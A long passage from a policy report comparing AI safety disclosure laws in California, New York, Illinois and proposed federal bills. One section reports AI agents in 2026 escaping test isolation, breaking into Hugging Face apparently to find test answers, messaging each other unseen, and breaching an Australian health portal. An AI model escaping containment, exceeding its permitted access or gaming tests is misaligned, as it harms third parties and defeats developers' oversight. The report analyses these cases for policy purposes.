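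These cases are better arguments for disclosure than for acting before harm occurs. Smoking had already killed many people when the first warning labels appeared. Academics had published the internet's weaknesses, but no one had decided to fix them. The oil companies are the closest match, because they foresaw a harm that had barely begun. But independent scientists were making similar projections at the time, so the companies' figures would have added more authority than new information to the warnings.

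The warnings also proved right in all three cases. A fair test would include technologies whose predicted dangers never arrived, where early rules brought costs and no benefit, but the California Report has no such case. Some commenters on the draft complained that it described policy successes and left out failures. Others said that AI companies had been far more open about safety than tobacco or oil companies. Bommasani and colleagues replied in part that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies had the same motives.

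The nuclear example is also of limited help, because physicists could predict an explosion from well-tested theory, whereas the California Report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. This immaturity makes it hard to justify any particular safeguard in advance, but it is a good reason to collect information. A modest disclosure mandate would be a tolerable burden even if the worst fears proved wrong.

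### How SB 53 became a disclosure law

Wiener returned with SB 53, which three advocacy groups sponsored, according to an analysis by the California Legislature: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Legislators then weakened the bill. Drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* show that they removed provisions in an earlier version that required independent audits from 2030 and let the attorney general update the definition of the models covered. They also deleted a requirement that developers describe their safety procedures "in specific detail".

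The California Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Governor Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

SB 53 follows the California Report in relying on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers, but departs from its advice on which companies to cover. The report advised against using training computation alone, because it is a poor indicator of how people use a model, and against using general measures of company size, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential models. SB 53 uses computation to decide which developers it covers and revenue to decide which of them have the heavier duties.

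### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in full on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, falls under the EU's extra duties but not under California's law. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

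Most duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Biased hiring decisions and most fraud therefore fall outside these duties, even if they become common.

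Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making an important change, publish the new version and a justification. Zhu found that developers often left important changes out of their descriptions of revisions. This rule makes such omissions riskier, although it does not require a copy with the changes marked.

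Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card is enough if it contains this information. The deadline would have prevented some of the late reports of 2025.

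A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and death or injury results;
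- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four therefore require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. Developers would usually not have to report near misses either, which aviation's confidential reporting system was set up to collect. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed this gap.

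The law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as engineers with no safety role, are covered only by the state's general whistleblower law. An employer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If covered employees sue and show that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

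The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the penalty clause names only large developers. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in more than $500 million a year. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model trained with $500 million of computation could have cost $50 million.

Much of the information is not made public. California's public records law does not cover incident reports, whistleblower reports, or the summaries that large developers send the state, normally every three months, about risks from internal use of their models. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish information about incidents, but only in anonymous, combined form. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They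 must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised on a text that borrowed much from California's law but kept several of New York's provisions. As had happened in California, the final text dropped the duty to avoid danger and instead required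 companies to describe how they deal with it.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of covered developers, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents match California's almost word for word. However, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe their safety practices "in detail", close to the wording that California's legislators had deleted. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has, so they cannot wait until an internal investigation is complete.

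The most important difference between the New York and California laws may be who administers them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, will be able to write rules under the act. California's Office of Emergency Services has no general power to write rules. Large developers will fund the New York office and must file a statement naming their main owners. They also need the office's approval to report on internal risks less often than every three months, whereas in California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself.

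### The audit in Illinois

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law closely follows the other two, but from 1 January 2028 every large frontier developer must also hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the section on safety frameworks. The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply and include recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026).

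| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Shutdown capability | Required | No | No | No |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
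| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of computation cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of computation cost | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The audit addresses the main weakness of California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and so depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An auditor can check by examining test records that outsiders don't see.

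However, an auditor who checks compliance with a framework doesn't judge the framework's quality, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards, while commenters on the California Report described the evaluation of AI models as an immature field without agreed standards. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Under the same arrangement, accounting firms helped some clients get around the rules before Enron collapsed.

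Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to federal securities law because Illinois leaves it to the public to judge which models are good or bad. The comparison suits the published frameworks but fits less well with the public's ability to respond. An investor who distrusts a company's accounts can sell the shares, but someone worried about an AI-assisted attack gains no protection by cancelling a subscription.

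### Why developers came to accept disclosure

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the Illinois bill. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, the company described the spread of similar state laws as "reverse federalism", in which a few large states in effect set a national standard. By then OpenAI was already subject to California's law and would soon be subject to New York's, so a third law with nearly the same definitions added little work apart from the audit.

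Anthropic supported disclosure earlier, proposing in July 2025 that the largest developers be required to publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and that lying about compliance be illegal. It suggested limiting these duties to companies with, for example, about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. It endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final vote. Anthropic already published both kinds of document, so a mandate would cost it less than it would cost a rival that did not, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less.

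Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53, warning that it would discourage entrepreneurs. Engine, which represents start-ups, argues that rules for the largest models also affect the small companies that build on them. This concern is reasonable because developers might pass on costs and delays, but the laws impose no reporting duties on a company that only uses someone else's model.

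CSIS sees an emerging consensus among states that developers should have to implement and publish safety frameworks. The leading developers were already doing this voluntarily, which probably made the laws easier for them to accept. It also makes it hard to tell how much the laws changed. At the least, they prevent companies that already publish from stopping, and they apply to companies that published little.

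### The free-speech objection

A more basic objection is that compelled disclosure violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court took a lenient approach to rules that make advertisers include purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company express a view on a disputed question.

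The federal appeals court for California took the stricter approach twice in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a law requiring online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Companies had to give those assessments to the state on request but did not have to publish them, so courts may block a disclosure mandate even if the information stays confidential.

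A frontier developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is likewise an opinion on a disputed question. California could reply that SB 53 requires developers to describe their own tests and procedures, not to take a position on lawful speech. The objection is weakest for plain facts, such as a model's release date or whether outsiders tested it. In November 2025 the same appeals court temporarily blocked California's law on climate risk reports but not its law on emissions figures, which is consistent with a distinction between judgements and facts. If judges apply that distinction to AI, the published risk assessments will be more vulnerable to legal challenge than the incident reports.

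### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published a framework for complying with it the month before. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, with risk tiers in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also continued to use its older safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

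The first public accusation came in February and concerned the older document. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

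In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that the new framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in every category. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers.

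OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capabilities "critical", the highest level, so it was not concealing every danger. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, and OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

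The legal question depends partly on facts that outsiders don't have. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears to have broken its own rule. If it assigned them privately, the dispute is over whether its system cards adequately summarised the results, as SB 53 requires. An auditor like the one Illinois will require could establish which happened. In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty over such a violation.

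Nobody could enforce companies' promises during the 2025 arguments over late model cards. SB 53 makes such promises binding but lets each company write its own. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that gets into trouble over a precise commitment has a reason to make the next version vaguer, and the law sets few minimum standards to prevent that.

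*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a November assessment from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls SB 53 a critical first step and praises it for relying on companies' expertise while giving government a way to check their claims. It also says California needs more capacity to evaluate models, must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

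The Carnegie assessment is a sympathetic review by people close to the policy. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the assessment and the California Report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the assessment, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. That office does not have to publish its first summary of the reports until 1 January 2027.

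## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the push for a US federal law

The first American disclosure mandate for frontier developers was federal, and it lasted less than 15 months. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations tell the government how they protected the model weights and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Congress had never passed the requirement into law, so an election was enough to end it, as later happened with the SEC's climate rule. California's SB 53 uses the same computation threshold, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in American state bills to Biden's order.

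### Federal moves against state laws

The Trump administration was more worried about state AI laws than about the lack of a federal one. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal rule, so people who wanted AI regulated had no reason to accept it.

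In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and New York and Illinois completed their frontier AI laws in the following months. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules.

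### Mythos and the voluntary scheme

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which future models with such abilities would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order would have gone well beyond requiring disclosure, because developers would have needed the government's approval to release such models.

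The administration debated the idea for months, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and some industry officials wanted 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the signed order allows up to 30 days.

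The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access and work with officials to select the partners who get the model next. The order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models.

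The two schemes would have given the government different information, although PPC Land describes Trump's as closely mirroring the Biden one he had revoked. Biden's order required developers to report on their training, security and tests. Trump's order lets officials examine the model itself if the developer agrees. This gives better evidence of what the model can do, but the test covers only hacking. Neither order required developers to publish anything.

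Most of the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine their models before release. The government could also compel developers under other laws. On 12 June it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the controls kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days.

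### The break-ins

The June scheme concerned models nearly ready for release, but the summer's most serious incidents involved models that developers were still training or testing. The incidents also involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, often using other software.

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got around the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, apparently to look for the answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. According to KQED, their instructions to hack did not include leaving the test environment. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

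According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its role on 21 July, calling the incident "unprecedented" (OpenAI, 2026). European Commission officials have said they heard from the company before the public did.

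OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. OpenAI's report said that in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was.

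In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent about the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face had caught the intruder and announced it, whereas the Australian government apparently knew nothing about the Medicare breach during those months.

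Other developers had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

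The companies told the public far more in these reports than American law required. But they chose when to publish and how to describe the incidents, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar ones remain undisclosed.

### Why California's law did not apply

In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the dangers behind it "hypothetical". He signed a narrower law, SB 53, instead. The Hugging Face break-in was one of the first of those dangers to become real, but state officials concluded that it did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Mission Local.

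The incident did not qualify as loss of control, the obvious category for it, because SB 53 counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The incident also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, and the rule on stolen model weights did not apply because the agents had taken another company's data.

The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, is harder to rule out because it does not require an injury. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but evading a barrier is not always deception, and the law also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Because crucial facts were not yet public, LawAI, a legal research group, concluded only that OpenAI might have had no legal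 duty to disclose the incident.

SB 53's other duties would not have informed the public promptly either. OpenAI did not have to publish a release report on the main model because it was for internal use, and large developers send their summaries of internal risks only to the state.

### Investigations and a request for stricter rules

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state could ask about the incident even though there had been no duty to report it.

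The Federal Trade Commission began its own inquiry that summer. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The commission can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not need a new law.

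A subpoena can obtain more information than a routine report does, including internal messages that a company would not volunteer. But officials have to know that something happened before they can ask about it, and they do not have to publish the answers. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion and OpenAI had kept quiet, both investigations might have had little to start from.

On 21 August, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to cover models during training and testing, and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. A year earlier, in a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

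The proposal defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face case well, but it would probably exclude an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring, as well as the agents that took over an abandoned German wiki, which held little confidential information.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that the monitoring would require staff and technology that smaller developers could not easily afford, and so would create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. OpenAI had made a similar point about small companies in its 2025 letter. The objection is serious if the rule covers every developer, but less so if it covers only those that train the largest models, who already spend enormous sums. But a small developer's agents could also break into someone else's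 systems, so limiting the rule to the largest models would save money but miss some incidents.

Information Age reported in November that Australia was planning tighter control of AI after the Medicare breach. Australia had a stronger reason than California to focus on notice to the government, because the victim was a public agency and officials had learned of the breach so late.

### The House bills

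Members of Congress were working on a federal law before any of these incidents became public. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that it also adopted and expanded the audit requirement in Illinois's bill. Specialised organisations licensed by the states would have audited large developers twice a year, with some protection from lawsuits.

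Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) described it as part of the broader June framework. The bill came two days after OpenAI's admission, but its main ideas were already in the June draft and the state laws, so they cannot have come from the Hugging Face incident.

The bill, H.R. 9925, uses California's computation threshold and adds duties as a developer grows. The table's figures come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years, and each group also has the duties of the groups listed above it.

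| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outsider audit compliance every year; register with the government |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed organisation continually assess whether safeguards are adequate |

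California classifies a developer as large based only on whether its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal test would cover a company that spent billions on training before it had many customers, but not a high-revenue company that spent little on AI. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them. If developers found ways to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover them, whereas the EU can designate a smaller model for coverage without changing its law.

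The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close the gap exposed by the Hugging Face incident. It counts unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so on that basis its report would have been due by 23 July.

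OpenAI's reporting deadline could have come much earlier, around the end of May, if the unauthorised internet access late that month already counted as a loss of control. That was about six weeks before the break-in. The bill does not define loss of control, or say whether a company "learns" a fact when one team sees it or when its leaders do. Those two points would determine whether the government was warned before the break-in or told only afterwards.

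Under the bill, the public might not have learned of the incident. Incident reports would go confidentially to the Under Secretary and to state attorneys general who ask for them. Congress and the president would get anonymous, combined figures once a year, starting by January 2028.

### Audits and emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act responds to complaints that California's law sets few minimum standards for safety frameworks and has no systematic check on compliance. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. An annual audit would check whether a large developer complied, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the results.

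For very large developers, a licensed organisation would go further and judge whether the safeguards were good enough. It would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. The bill calls safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe means an expected loss of $10 billion, so the safeguards would be adequate, but a 15 percent chance means an expected loss of $150 billion, so they would not. No one can yet estimate such a probability with much confidence, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

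The licensed organisations would need to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue them only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might take the work without that protection, since a single mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection also gives them less to fear from a careless assessment.

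Fines for breaking the disclosure rules could reach $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. A 30-day failure could cost $30 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Other federal officials could not use other powers to restrict a model on those grounds. The June export controls might have been open to challenge under this rule, depending on the government's reasons for imposing them.

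### The Senate bill and Anthropic's draft

On 24 September, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford announced their own transparency bill. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on a new office in the Commerce Department, together with federal and state attorneys general. The commission already has investigators and was examining the same companies, so it could begin enforcement sooner, but a specialised office might be better at judging technical reports.

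On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require organisations that evaluate models to have a licence. It would let the government block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act first, and the developer would challenge the order afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. A court hearing protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it could take too long in an emergency.

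### What would happen to the state laws

The June House draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the ban could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

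The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects, but with no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. The Act does not list whistleblower protection among the preempted subjects, so California's rules on it would probably survive.

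The word "new" might cover only obligations that states add after the federal law passes, which would leave SB 53 in force. But Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If the clause does displace those laws, California might be unable to enforce its own framework rules while developers prepare to meet the federal ones. The bill sets no later start date for preemption, but it would give developers up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire an auditor.

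Preemption had helped defeat the federal data breach bills because supporters of disclosure did not want to lose strong state laws. The FRONTIER Act offers them more in return than the 2025 moratorium did. It has daily fines, broader incident reporting and a stronger audit than any of the three states, and it lets state attorneys general sue to enforce the federal rules. Supporters who trust the states to strengthen their laws may still oppose it, since only Congress could close new gaps under a permanent federal standard. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, the company admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

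### After the November elections

Congress did little on AI before the elections. On 14 September, *Congress returns to session before midterms sprint* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the House would sit for only one week before the campaign and that no action on AI was expected. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

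In November the Democrats won both houses by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well, which Transformer thought made strong federal legislation much more likely.

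None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The House and Senate bills have sponsors from both parties, which should make that easier. President Trump would still have to sign any bill that passed, unless two thirds of each house voted to override his veto, and his administration has consistently wanted a light federal law that displaces the states' rules.

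## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The circumstances that seem to explain a mandate's success were often present in the failures too. At the end of 2026, supporters of a federal AI law could point to a series of publicised break-ins, three state laws to copy and large companies that wanted one national rule. Supporters of a federal data breach law had similar advantages in 2005, but Congress never passed one.

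### Six conditions in twelve cases

Six conditions recur in the histories of these mandates:

- Hidden harm: the people at risk could not see the harm, or its cause, for themselves.
- Failed voluntary scheme: companies had an organised way of disclosing without a law, and its gaps were public knowledge.
- Trigger: a dated and widely reported event put the subject before lawmakers.
- Template: companies or states already had a practice or rule that lawmakers could copy.
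- Split industry: some large companies backed the mandate, or wanted one uniform rule instead of several.
- Compromise: disclosure took the place of a stricter control that lawmakers had before them.

The table shows which conditions held when lawmakers decided. "Partly" means a condition held in a weaker form or for only part of the case.

| Case | Outcome | Hidden harm | Failed voluntary scheme | Trigger | Template | Split industry | Compromise |
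|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts, 1933–34 | Passed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toxic releases, 1986 | Passed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Passed | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data breaches, California, 2002 | Passed | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clinical trial results, 2007 | Passed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
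| EU rules for general-purpose AI, 2023–24 | Passed | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| State frontier AI laws, 2025–26 | Passed | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cigarette warnings, 1965 | Weak | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Medical errors, 1999–2005 | Refused | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Data breaches, Congress, from 2005 | Never passed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
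| Climate risk, SEC, 2024 | Suspended | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Federal frontier AI law, 2026 | Pending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Some of these codes are debatable. The release of ChatGPT counts as part of a trigger in Europe because it drew enormous attention, although it hurt nobody. Hidden harm is coded as only "partly" present in the AI laws passed before the 2026 break-ins because outsiders could not see the dangers inside a model, but few of those dangers had yet become real. The drug industry is coded as partly split because several companies set up their own trial registries while others resisted registration, but this is weak evidence of what they wanted from the 2007 act.

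### What separates success from failure

The mandates that passed had about as many of the conditions as those that came out weak or failed. Counting each "yes" as one and each "partly" as a half, the seven that passed had an average of 3.6 conditions, and the four that came out weak or failed had an average of 3.5. California's breach law passed with two conditions, while the federal version had four and failed.

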